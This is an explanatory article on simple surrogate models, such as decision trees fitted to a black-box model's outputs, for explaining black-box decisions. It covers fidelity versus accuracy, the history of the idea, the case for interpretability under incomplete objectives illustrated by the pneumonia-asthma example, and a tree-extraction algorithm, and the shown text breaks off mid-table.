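# Simple Surrogate Models for Explaining Black-Box Decisions When the Objective Is Incomplete

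## What a surrogate model is

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one to show roughly how the complicated one decides. Suppose a hospital uses a large neural network to score each departing patient's risk of coming back within thirty days. The network takes in several hundred items from the patient's record and returns a number between 0 and 1, and the hospital treats 0.5 or more as high risk. Nobody on the ward can tell what drives the score, so an analyst runs the network on several thousand old records and fits a decision tree to the scores. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. This one first splits patients by whether they were in hospital in the year before this stay. Those who were are high risk if they take more than five medicines, and those who were not are high risk if they are over 80. Everyone else is low risk.

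The surrogate's rule is meant to be simple enough for a doctor to remember and question. People who train a complicated model often give it a target that omits something its users care about, and someone who knows the hospital wards may notice the omission when they see the rule.

The complicated model is the black-box model, written f, and the tree is the surrogate, written g. "Black box" is a statement about access. As Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, put it, the analyst can feed in an input and observe the output, and has no view of the internals. Two different questions then arise about g. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of f on a stated set of inputs. Its accuracy is how closely its outputs match what really happened. Accuracy is a property of f as well, whereas fidelity only makes sense for a copy. Ten invented patients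 show how far the two can come apart:

| Patient | In hospital in past year | Medicines | Age | Score from f | Risk by f | Risk by g | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9 | 74 | 0.81 | high | high | yes |
| 2 | yes | 7 | 58 | 0.67 | high | high | no |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 61 | 0.31 | low | low | no |
| 4 | yes | 2 | 77 | 0.42 | low | low | yes |
| 5 | no | 2 | 85 | 0.63 | high | high | yes |
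| 6 | no | 8 | 88 | 0.77 | high | high | no |
| 7 | no | 1 | 45 | 0.08 | low | low | no |
| 8 | no | 8 | 70 | 0.35 | low | low | yes |
| 9 | no | 11 | 66 | 0.58 | high | low | yes |
| 10 | no | 9 | 53 | 0.27 | low | low | no |

The tree agrees with the network on nine patients out of ten, so its fidelity is 90%. The network is right about six patients and the tree about five. Both are wrong about patients 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a tree that copied the network more closely would still be wrong about those four. The tree differs from the network only on patient 9, where the tree is wrong, but a disagreement could also have corrected an error by the network. For yes-or-no answers, f and g are either both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. High fidelity therefore keeps the surrogate's accuracy close to the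 black box's, whether that accuracy is high or low. Burger (2026) concludes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that fidelity and accuracy need separate checks, because a surrogate may copy its target's errors and spurious relationships.

When predictions are numerical, a surrogate's fidelity to the model is less closely tied to its accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measured fit with R-squared, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The linear surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs, while the network scored 0.87 against the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the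 costs scored 0.78, so it would have been a better choice than the surrogate for forecasting costs, even though the surrogate closely matched the network. This is one dataset and one network, and the size of the gap may be peculiar to them.

### The general problem

Fitting a surrogate is an optimisation problem, and nearly every method in the field is a way of solving some version of it:

$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(g(x),f(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(g)$$

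Here 𝒢 is a class of models that people can read, such as short decision trees, lists of rules, or weighted sums with few terms. Q, the query distribution, is the distribution of inputs on which the analyst runs f to obtain training data. L measures the disagreement between the outputs of f and the surrogate on one input. For yes-or-no answers, L can be 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, and for probabilities it can be the squared difference. 𝔼 is the average over inputs drawn from Q. The last term penalizes the surrogate's size, with a weight λ that the analyst sets.

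Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the first part as an average over a finite set of inputs and place it beside the formula for ordinary supervised learning. The only difference is that surrogate fitting compares the model's output with f(x) instead of the true outcome y. Labels are therefore easy to obtain, since the analyst can run f on as many inputs as the budget allows, including invented patients. The true outcome no longer appears in the formula, so optimisation does not pull g towards it.

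Without the size term, the best copy of a complicated model would usually be another complicated model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) also states the design goal as a fidelity term plus λ times a simplicity term, and lists tree depth and number of rules among the things one might penalise. In the hospital example, a tree's size is its number of nodes, counting both questions and answers, so the three-question tree has size seven. A fourth question, asking whether patients of 80 or under with no recent stay take more than ten medicines, would make the tree agree with the black box on patient 9 and raise the match on these ten patients to 100%, but it would add two nodes. Disagreement would fall by 0.1 and the penalty would rise by 2λ, so the larger tree is better only if λ is below 0.05. Few analysts have an intuition for what λ should be. Many would rather set a cap ("at most three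 questions") and minimise disagreement within it, and Poyiadzi and colleagues treat caps and penalties as two formulations that suit different users.

Q is easier to overlook than λ, but it affects the result at least as much. If the analyst had run the network only on patients over 65, the tree would describe the network's behavior on those patients, and nothing in the tree would reveal the restriction. The distribution used for fitting can also differ from the one later used to check the match. Burger distinguishes the two and defines fidelity only relative to the second. A statement that "the surrogate is 90% faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs on which the match was checked.

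### Global and local surrogates

The choice of Q also separates the two main kinds of surrogate. A global surrogate covers all the inputs that f is meant to handle, so Q is the training data or something that resembles it. A local surrogate covers the neighbourhood of one input, so Q is concentrated on cases close to that one. The hospital's tree is global. To explain patient 9 alone, an analyst could generate a few thousand slightly altered versions of that patient's record, run the network on each, and fit a small weighted sum to the scores. The sum might show that, for patients much like this one, the score rises with each added medicine and barely changes with age. The analyst could not use it to explain patient 5's score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this kind, which approximates any classifier around a single prediction with a model that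 people can interpret.

A local surrogate can achieve high fidelity more easily than a global one. A boundary that winds across the whole input space may be nearly straight within a small patch, where a straight line will copy it well. But a local surrogate has less of what Poyiadzi and colleagues call coverage, the extent of the region that the surrogate describes. They treat coverage as a sliding scale from global to local, and they point out that a region can become so small that an accurate and readable model of it is useless. One of their experiments also shows why local explanations need careful reading. They trained a neural network on a standard toy problem with two inputs, picked one point, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network inside circles of different radius around it. The first input had a positive weight in the widest circle but a negative weight in smaller ones. The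 explanation of that input's effect changed sign only because the person doing the explaining chose a different radius, since the point and the network stayed the same.

If the black-box model f applies quite different rules to two groups of inputs, a global surrogate such as a short tree may blend those rules into one that fits neither group. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes this risk as smoothing away distinct regimes.

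### The engineer's surrogate

Engineers also use the term "surrogate model", but for models meant to save time rather than to explain. A simulation of the airflow over a wing can take hours, so a designer who wants to compare ten thousand wing shapes can't simulate them all. The designer runs the simulation on a few hundred shapes, fits a fast approximation to the results, and uses that to search for a good shape. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) defines surrogate models in this sense, as models that need little computation and approximate ones that need more. They are also commonly called emulators. An emulator doesn't have to be readable, and many are themselves neural networks. In the hospital, by contrast, the network already answers in a fraction of a second, so speed would be no reason to replace it with a tree.

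"Fidelity" also means different things in the two fields. The glossary in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines it in simulation as how accurately a solver represents the physical phenomenon, and in explanation as how accurately the simple model mimics the black box. An engineer's high-fidelity model is therefore close to what machine learning calls an accurate model. A reader who applies the engineering sense to explanations will take a high fidelity score as evidence about the world, when it is only evidence about f.

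### Where the idea came from

People were the first black boxes explained with surrogate models. The psychologist Paul Hoffman wanted to know how clinicians combine test scores into a judgment. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), he fitted a weighted sum separately to the ratings of two judges, who had each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information per person. The sums correlated .948 with one judge's ratings and .829 with the other's. For the first judge, the correlation on a separate sample of profiles was still .937, higher than the agreement between the judge's own ratings on two occasions some days apart (.876).

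Another case in the paper is a psychologist who rated people's sociability and described the method at length. By this account, some pairs of scales mattered only in combination, and some scores counted only when extreme. A model built to that description correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but also warned against arguing from a sample of one.

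Hoffman did not conclude that the judges were adding up weighted scores in their heads, because two different formulas can give identical answers. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY equals X + Y whenever X + Y is not negative, so a judge's ratings could not show which of the two the judge "used". Hoffman therefore called such models "paramorphic", a word he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystals. Likewise, a fitted formula can be a true description at one level and leave the underlying process open, even when it predicts perfectly. Later writers have sometimes been less careful. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write that a decision tree mirrors the computation of the black box as long as it is a good approximation. Hoffman's example counts against that,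 because a good approximation shows only that the tree matches the outputs, which the black box could compute in a completely different way.

Machine learning took up the idea in the mid-1990s, when neural networks had begun to outperform decision trees on many tasks but were hard to interpret. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree by querying a trained network. It treats the network as a black box, so it would work on other opaque models too. They capped each tree at 15 questions and reported both accuracy and fidelity. On a heart-disease dataset, the network classified 84.5% of test patients correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the accuracies were again about three points apart (90.6%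 and 87.6%), but the two models agreed on only 85.7% of cases. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tree is a good copy of the network, because two models can be wrong equally often but on different cases.

In all four of their domains, the extracted trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. On the heart data, C4.5's accuracy was 71.0%. Eshbaugh found the reverse with insurance costs. A likely reason for the difference is that a tree learner runs short of examples as it splits them into ever smaller groups, and a network can label as many new examples as the learner needs. A linear model with only a few weights doesn't have this shortage, so training it on the network's outputs instead of the original data doesn't make it more accurate.

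Leo Breiman and Nong Shang's "born-again trees" of 1996 started from a different black box, a large collection of decision trees that vote. According to *Born-again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020), Breiman and Shang used the collection to generate a dataset and then grew a single tree on it, with accuracy close to that of the whole collection. Vidal and colleagues looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the collection on every possible input. They proved this problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases, but their algorithm finds the optimum for a range of practical datasets. The resulting tree has perfect fidelity but may still be too large to read.

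The technique later became famous as a way to make models smaller. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) introduced "model compression" for settings where storage or computing power is scarce, such as hearing aids. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Lei Jimmy Ba and Caruana later explained that the method passes unlabelled data through the large model, collects its scores, and trains a small model on them. They recalled that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the collections of models they copied and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the practice of training one model on another's outputs its lasting name, distillation. They trained the small model on the large one's full set of probabilities, not just its top answer. On a test of handwritten digits, their large network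 made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large one's probabilities.

A surrogate model for explanation is made by distilling a black-box model into a type of model that people can read. Bucila, Hinton and their colleagues wanted models that needed less storage and computation, and did not require them to be readable. Their procedures produced a smaller neural network that was just as hard to read as the original.

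## Deciding whether an unclear objective calls for a surrogate

A readable surrogate takes work to fit and is usually less exact than the black box it copies, so an analyst who can run the black box on any input might do better to test it directly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known reason for wanting something readable anyway. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and it traces the need for interpretability to "an incompleteness in the problem formalization".

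### Incompleteness and uncertainty

People expect a system to be safe and non-discriminatory as well as accurate, but developers can only optimise what they can compute. Nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that people fall back on interpretability in such cases. If people can see how the system reasons, they can judge its reasoning by criteria they cannot compute.

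Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify uncertainty and reason about it formally, whether it is in an estimate of a missile's location or in the variance from a small dataset or poor sensors. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified.

The hospital's readmission network could have both problems. Suppose its score for patient 5 is 0.63, and the analyst calculates that the limited training data leave a margin of 0.08 either way. More records would narrow the margin. But the network's target is whether a patient comes back within thirty days, which doesn't count deaths at home, and the margin doesn't account for that omission. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a readmission model on 195,901 patients and found that even an age of 90 or more barely raised the predicted risk. One possible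 reason they give is that some very elderly patients die at home.

One way to write the contrast is to split the full cost of using f into two parts:

$$J(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[m(x,f(x))\big]$$

Here ℓ is the error that the developers measure against the true outcome y, and m is the loss from whatever they left out. With n test patients, the statistical error in estimating the first term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Adding patients doesn't help estimate the second term until someone writes m down. Training optimizes only the first term, so it can make m much worse to get a tiny improvement in ℓ.

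Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios of incompleteness. A surrogate fits best where objectives are mismatched, meaning the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Their example is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor who read a summary of its choices might notice it kept recommending regimens few patients could follow. Ethics is a similar case. A lender may want a fair classifier but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode. Even a lender who encodes protections for particular groups may miss a bias nobody had considered. For example, researchers noticed gender bias in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) only after building them.

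In safety, the objective is incomplete because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A short tree helps less here because it describes what the system does in most cases, and a dangerous failure may be rare. In scientific work, the goal is knowledge, which no one can fully specify in advance. A surrogate can suggest hypotheses about f, but they apply to nature only if f is right. In the remaining scenario, two objectives such as privacy and prediction quality are each well defined, but people do not know how much of one they must give up for the other. An analyst can measure both at several settings of the system, and a readable account of f adds little to those measurements.

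Doshi-Velez and Kim also hypothesize that global explanations matter more for science and for detecting bias, while local ones matter more for justifying a particular decision. On that view, a hospital looking for something missing from its objective would want a global surrogate.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had reached a similar conclusion by considering why people ask for interpretations. The common metrics for evaluating a model require only its predictions and the true answers. If people who have those metrics still want an interpretation, Lipton infers, they must care about something the metrics miss. They want one when the formal objective differs from what matters when the model is used. A hiring algorithm, for instance, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but developers typically cannot optimise directly for ethics or legality. Lipton also includes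 cases in which the world changes after training, sometimes because people act on the model's predictions.

Wanting an explanation is a weaker reason to build a surrogate than needing the explanation. Lipton concedes that people may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. An incomplete objective isn't enough to justify a surrogate either. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, hold that any encoding of human goals into an objective is necessarily incomplete. If so, every trained model meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness condition, and the decision depends on how much the omissions matter in practice.

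### When no explanation is needed

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second condition, since its mistakes could kill people.

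Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, extends the exemption to a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds sooner. Robbins argues that the system cannot do harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before. In a footnote, he notes the worry that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the system finds one.

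A system exempt from explanation may also need one later. Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, replied to Doshi-Velez and Kim that a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong, and then people suddenly want to know why. Surrogates have an advantage here because an analyst can fit one long after deployment, provided someone has kept a working copy of f and a record of the inputs it received.

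### The pneumonia models

The standard example of a readable rule exposing an omission comes from a mid-1990s project on the cost of health care. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.86), compared with 77% for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

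*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma probably went straight to hospital and often to intensive care. These patients also pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The care worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients.

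The objective had left out treatment. If t stands for the treatment a patient received, the records support an estimate of

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,t)$$

which averages over the treatments that doctors actually chose for patients like x. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know the risk of death if the patient is sent home. Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be:

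| Group | Given intensive care | Die with intensive care | Die if sent home | Die overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 6% | 25% | 7% |
| No asthma | 40% | 5% | 15% | 11% |

A model that fitted these records perfectly would predict a risk of 7% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the others. A hospital that admitted patients in order of predicted risk would therefore send the asthmatic patients home first, although they would be in the most danger there. Ten times as many records would make the 7% more precise but would not move it towards 25%.

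Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the pattern in the model, because it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate. Lipton presents the case as a failure of transfer, because once the hospital uses the model for admissions, asthmatic patients lose the care that had made them low-risk, and the model's predictions stop being true.

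No one in the asthma case fitted a surrogate, although people often cite it in support of explaining black boxes. The rule learner and the project's logistic regression were readable models trained on actual deaths, and both learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again in 2015, using 14,199 patients and a model that adds up one curve per item in the record plus a few terms for pairs of items. None of these models copied the neural network's outputs. The project's researchers inferred from the rule learner that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and Caruana and colleagues report no test of that inference.

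The researchers knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They dropped the network because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to send them home. They used logistic regression instead, in which someone could correct the asthma weight by hand.

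### The argument for a surrogate, premise by premise

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for interpretability in general. To reach the conclusion that an analyst should fit a surrogate, the argument needs these premises:

1. The objective omits something its users care about.
2. The behaviour of f reflects the omission.
3. A person who cannot write down the missing criterion can still recognise a rule that violates it.
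4. The surrogate keeps the violation visible.

The easiest premise to accept is that the objective leaves something out. This is false for a task like reading postal codes, where people want only the right answer, and it can be true for one user but not another, as with the insurer and the hospital.

The omission may not show up in f's behaviour. A hiring model trained only to predict productivity might still rank applicants lawfully. The researchers' inference about the pneumonia network is plausible, since the pattern was real and several kinds of model found it. But in Craven and Shavlik's promoter-recognition work, a network and a tree of similar accuracy disagreed on one case in seven, so a rule in one model is weak evidence about another. This favours surrogates, because a tree fitted to the pneumonia network's own scores and containing a question about asthma would have been much better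 evidence about the network than a separate model trained on the same patients.

Some omissions affect f without producing any objectionable rule. Robbins mentions an algorithm that classifies moles as malignant or harmless and performs worse on dark skin, though it does not use skin colour as a reason for its answers. A surrogate copies outputs whether they are right or wrong, so its rules could look sensible. To find the fault, someone has to compare error rates across skin tones.

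Robbins also disputes the idea that people can recognise what they cannot write down. Suppose a bank gets an explanation for each loan its model rejects. The explanation is useful only if someone at the bank knows which considerations are acceptable. But if someone does, Robbins argues, the bank can program those considerations into an ordinary algorithm and does not need machine learning.

This argument seems too hasty. The doctors could see that asthma should not count in favour of sending a patient home, but that knowledge would not have given them a formula for combining the other 45 items in the record. Rejecting a bad consideration takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones with their weights. Robbins's argument is stronger for unfamiliar considerations. If a diagnostic model relied on a very specific eye colour, a doctor could not tell from the explanation alone whether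 that was a discovery or a mistake, and would have to test it. The 2015 pneumonia model raised the same question when it associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as with asthma but called for further investigation. People can also miss a bad rule because it looks plausible. For example, a ward doctor may accept a readmission tree that puts a frail patient at low risk, assuming that the prediction reflects good care at home.

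The last premise, that the surrogate keeps the violation visible, is the one most likely to be false for a simple surrogate. Caruana reports that the rule learner of the 1990s found the asthma pattern but had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers saw the patterns for those conditions only in the newer model, about twenty years later. Someone reading the original rules could have corrected the asthma pattern and believed there were no other problems.

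A penalty on size can have the same effect on a surrogate. Suppose 3% of patients have asthma and f wrongly rates all of them low-risk. A tree with no question about asthma rates them all high-risk and matches f on everyone else, so its fidelity is 97%. Adding a question about asthma would raise fidelity by 0.03 but, as with the extra question for patient 9, add 2λ to the size penalty. For any λ above 0.015, the fitting procedure therefore selects the tree that hides the fault. The analyst can lower λ, but the tree then grows, and the asthma question may end up among dozens of others.

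Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note a more general criticism of separate explanatory models, that approximations fitted after the fact merely rationalise a black box's decisions. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* contains a reply from the philosophy of science: scientists gain real understanding from idealised models that misdescribe their subject in known ways, and an explanatory model can work the same way. This answers the claim that no approximation can explain anything, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular tree will be useful, because its simplifications may have removed what the reader was looking for.

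### Testing or explaining

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, rejects the starting point of this argument. Krishnan holds that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. In Krishnan's view, they can often pursue that end directly, and they overlook other solutions when they treat interpretability as the problem.

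*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2021) answers Krishnan's complaint about meaning by separating interpretability from explainability and defining interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation. Krishnan's other point, about discrimination, matters more for deciding whether to fit a surrogate. According to Buijsman's summary in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), Krishnan holds that developers can identify biases from the distribution of a model's outcomes alone, and can correct many of them without understanding the model.

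That is right when someone has named the groups to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument concerns biases that nobody thought of, and searching for those can mean comparing many more groups. Twenty yes-or-no items in a record define 9,920 groups if one combines up to three items. A computer can compare outcomes for all of them and will find many differences, most of them harmless. A person still has to decide which are objectionable, and might find it easier to start with a page of rules.

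Other critics hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. Buijsman replies that accuracy doesn't guarantee good decisions, because people have to use the system. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and were right 55.5% of the time without help. When they had advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time. The advice didn't help largely because people kept their own first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. The experiment supports Buijsman's reply, but it is weak evidence for surrogates because it did not test whether an explanation would have helped. Buijsman accepts that current explanations typically fall short of their goals. He recommends giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

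The pneumonia case is a more direct reply. The network accurately predicted deaths under the care patients had received, and measuring that accuracy more carefully would not have exposed the problem. Measuring accuracy on the decision the researchers cared about might have exposed it, but they could not ethically send asthmatic patients home at random to see who died.

*All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend less on transparency than on understanding why a decision is correct. A surrogate only describes how f tends to decide, so a patient who wants to know whether the decision was right also needs medical reasons.

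The choice therefore depends largely on whether anyone can write down the missing criterion. If so, the analyst should test f directly, because writing the criterion down turns the incompleteness into an uncertainty that ordinary statistics can handle. For pneumonia triage, the criterion might be that adding asthma to a patient's record must never lower the risk score. The analyst takes a few thousand records, runs f on each with and without asthma, and counts how often the score is lower with it. If 3,000 randomly drawn records produce no violation, the analyst can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.1% on records of that kind.

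Even a written test can be too narrow. The pneumonia records also note wheezing, which might carry the same pattern, so the analyst should also compare groups of real patients with and without asthma. If f fails, its developers can retrain it under a constraint. Caruana warns that removing variables such as asthma from the data does not solve the problem. Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list interpretable models as only one route to accountability, alongside inspecting outputs, testing performance before and after release, and guaranteeing properties by design.

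If nobody can write the criterion down and mistakes could do serious harm, a readable model may help, either as a surrogate for f or as a replacement for it. On the pneumonia data, the readable model from 2015 had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. If the analyst uses a surrogate and a doctor objects to one of its rules, the objection is usually specific enough to turn into a test. The analyst should run that test on f, because the simplification may have produced the rule.

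## Querying the black box and fitting a decision tree

To build a surrogate, the analyst chooses a set of inputs, runs f on each, fits g to the outputs, and checks g against f on inputs not used in the fitting. With 5,000 old records, the hospital's analyst might run the network on all of them, fit a tree to the results for 4,000, and count how often the tree and the network agree on the other 1,000. Any program that learns decision trees can do the fitting.

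*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure oracle coaching, with f as the oracle, and describes it as naive. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used it as the baseline for their own method in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. They ran f on its training inputs and fitted a 31-node tree with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the question at each node that best separates the different answers.

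If f returns a score, the analyst also has to choose whether to fit the tree to the score or to the high-or-low label. Patient 1 (0.81) and patient 5 (0.63) are both high risk, so a tree fitted to labels treats them alike. A tree fitted to scores can separate them, and each of its leaves (the end points that give the tree's answers) holds an average score. But it may use one of its few questions to separate 0.63 from 0.81, which doesn't change who counts as high risk.

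### Why deep branches run short of data

If every question in a tree splits the cases evenly, a node d questions below the top receives only 1/2^d of them. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest on 404 patients to predict diabetes risk from 384 items per patient. In a balanced tree of 31 nodes, the lowest questions would each be based on about 50 of those patients, and in a lopsided tree some would be based on far fewer.

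With few patients and many items, some items will separate f's answers by luck. Suppose ten patients reach a node, f rates five of them high and five low, and every item in the record is a coin toss unrelated to f. A given item then has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. With 384 items, the chance that at least one does so is 53%. CART would split on such an item, and a doctor checking the surrogate for something missing from the objective might then object to a rule that f does not follow.

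The analyst can avoid this by generating artificial patients who would reach the node and running f on them. The methods differ in how they generate these patients.

### Generating inputs for each node

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1990s algorithm, collects the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to a node and generates complete inputs that satisfy them. It draws each item's value at random from that item's own distribution in the training data, using frequency counts for discrete items and a smoothed curve for continuous ones. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated combined, before choosing each question.

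TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order, expanding the node with the highest priority first. A node's priority is the share of inputs that reach it times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% agreement, has priority 0.02. A node that 10% reach, with 70% agreement, has priority 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. A node becomes a leaf once the samples show, with 95% confidence, that f gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs there.

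A single TREPAN question can combine several conditions, as in "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", so counting questions understates the size of its trees. In recognising protein-coding DNA, its trees averaged 10 questions, against 155 for the standard algorithm C4.5. Those 10 questions contained 36 conditions, which is still far fewer than C4.5's 155 questions.

Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it loses the connections between them. Suppose half the hospital's patients are younger, with an average age of 50 and about two medicines each, and half are older, with an average age of 78 and about eight medicines each. To sample patients over 80, TREPAN would draw their number of medicines from the whole population, so roughly half of them would take about two.

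Breiman and Shang's born-again trees of 1996 use rejection sampling, drawing inputs from the whole distribution and discarding those that don't reach the node. This preserves any dependence between features. However, if only 1% of inputs reach a node, the program needs about 100,000 draws to keep 1,000. It can check the path's conditions before running f, so each discarded draw takes little computation, but with any fixed number of draws, deep nodes again get too few inputs. Bastani and colleagues avoid discarding draws by sampling directly from the part of the distribution that satisfies the path's conditions.

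### The algorithm step by step

The first step is to estimate the distribution of inputs, P, from the training data. Bastani and colleagues fit a mixture of K axis-aligned Gaussians, using a standard procedure called expectation maximisation:

$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\phi_j\prod_{i=1}^{d}\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_{ji},\sigma_{ji}^2)$$

Here d is the number of items, φ_j is the share of inputs in group j, and μ_ji and σ_ji are the mean and standard deviation of item i in that group. "Axis-aligned" means that the items vary independently within a group, so any connection between age and medicines can come only from differences between groups. This assumption is crude, but with 384 items a full table of variances and covariances would have 73,920 distinct entries per group, too many to estimate from 404 patients.

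Next, the algorithm takes a leaf N and gathers the conditions C_N on the path to it. Each condition compares one item with a threshold, so together they give every item a lower limit s_i and an upper limit t_i, either of which may be infinite. To draw an input within these limits, the algorithm first picks a group, with probability proportional to

$$\phi_j\,q_{j1}\,q_{j2}\cdots q_{jd},\qquad q_{ji}=F_{ji}(t_i)-F_{ji}(s_i)$$

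where F_ji(t) is the chance that item i is at most t for a member of group j, which the algorithm gets from the normal distribution. Each q_ji is therefore the chance that item i falls within its limits. The algorithm then draws each item from that group's Gaussian, truncated to the limits. In the example of the two groups of patients, let the standard deviation of age be 10 years in the younger group and 8 in the older. The chance of being over 80 is then 0.1% in the younger group and 40% in the older one, so 99.7% of the sampled patients over 80 come from the older group and take about eight medicines, as real ones do.

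The algorithm draws n such inputs, runs f on them, and looks for the best question. It measures how mixed f's answers are by the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the node get different answers, and weights this by the share of all inputs that reach the node:

$$H(f,C)=\Big(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)\cdot\Pr[C]$$

The gain from splitting the leaf on item i at threshold t is the fall in this quantity:

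$$G(i,t)=H(f,C_N)-\big[H(f,C_{\text{low}})+H(f,C_{\text{high}})\big]$$

C_low is C_N with the added condition that item i is at most t, and C_high is C_N with the condition that item i is above t.

The algorithm finds the item and threshold with the highest gain for each leaf. It then splits the leaf whose best gain is highest and labels each new leaf with the answer f gives most often there. It repeats this until the tree reaches its size limit or no split has any gain.

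Suppose the analyst regrows the hospital's tree this way, and the first question is again whether the patient was in hospital in the past year. In this invented example, 40% of inputs reach the "yes" leaf. Of 1,000 patients sampled there, the network rates 600 high and 400 low, so the impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, and H is 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192. The analyst compares two possible questions:

| Branch | Sampled patients | Rated high by f | Gini impurity | Share of all inputs | H |
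|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 medicines | 600 | 540 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.0432 |
| 5 medicines or fewer | 400 | 60 | 0.255 | 0.16 | 0.0408 |
| Over 75 | 500 | 350 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.0840 |
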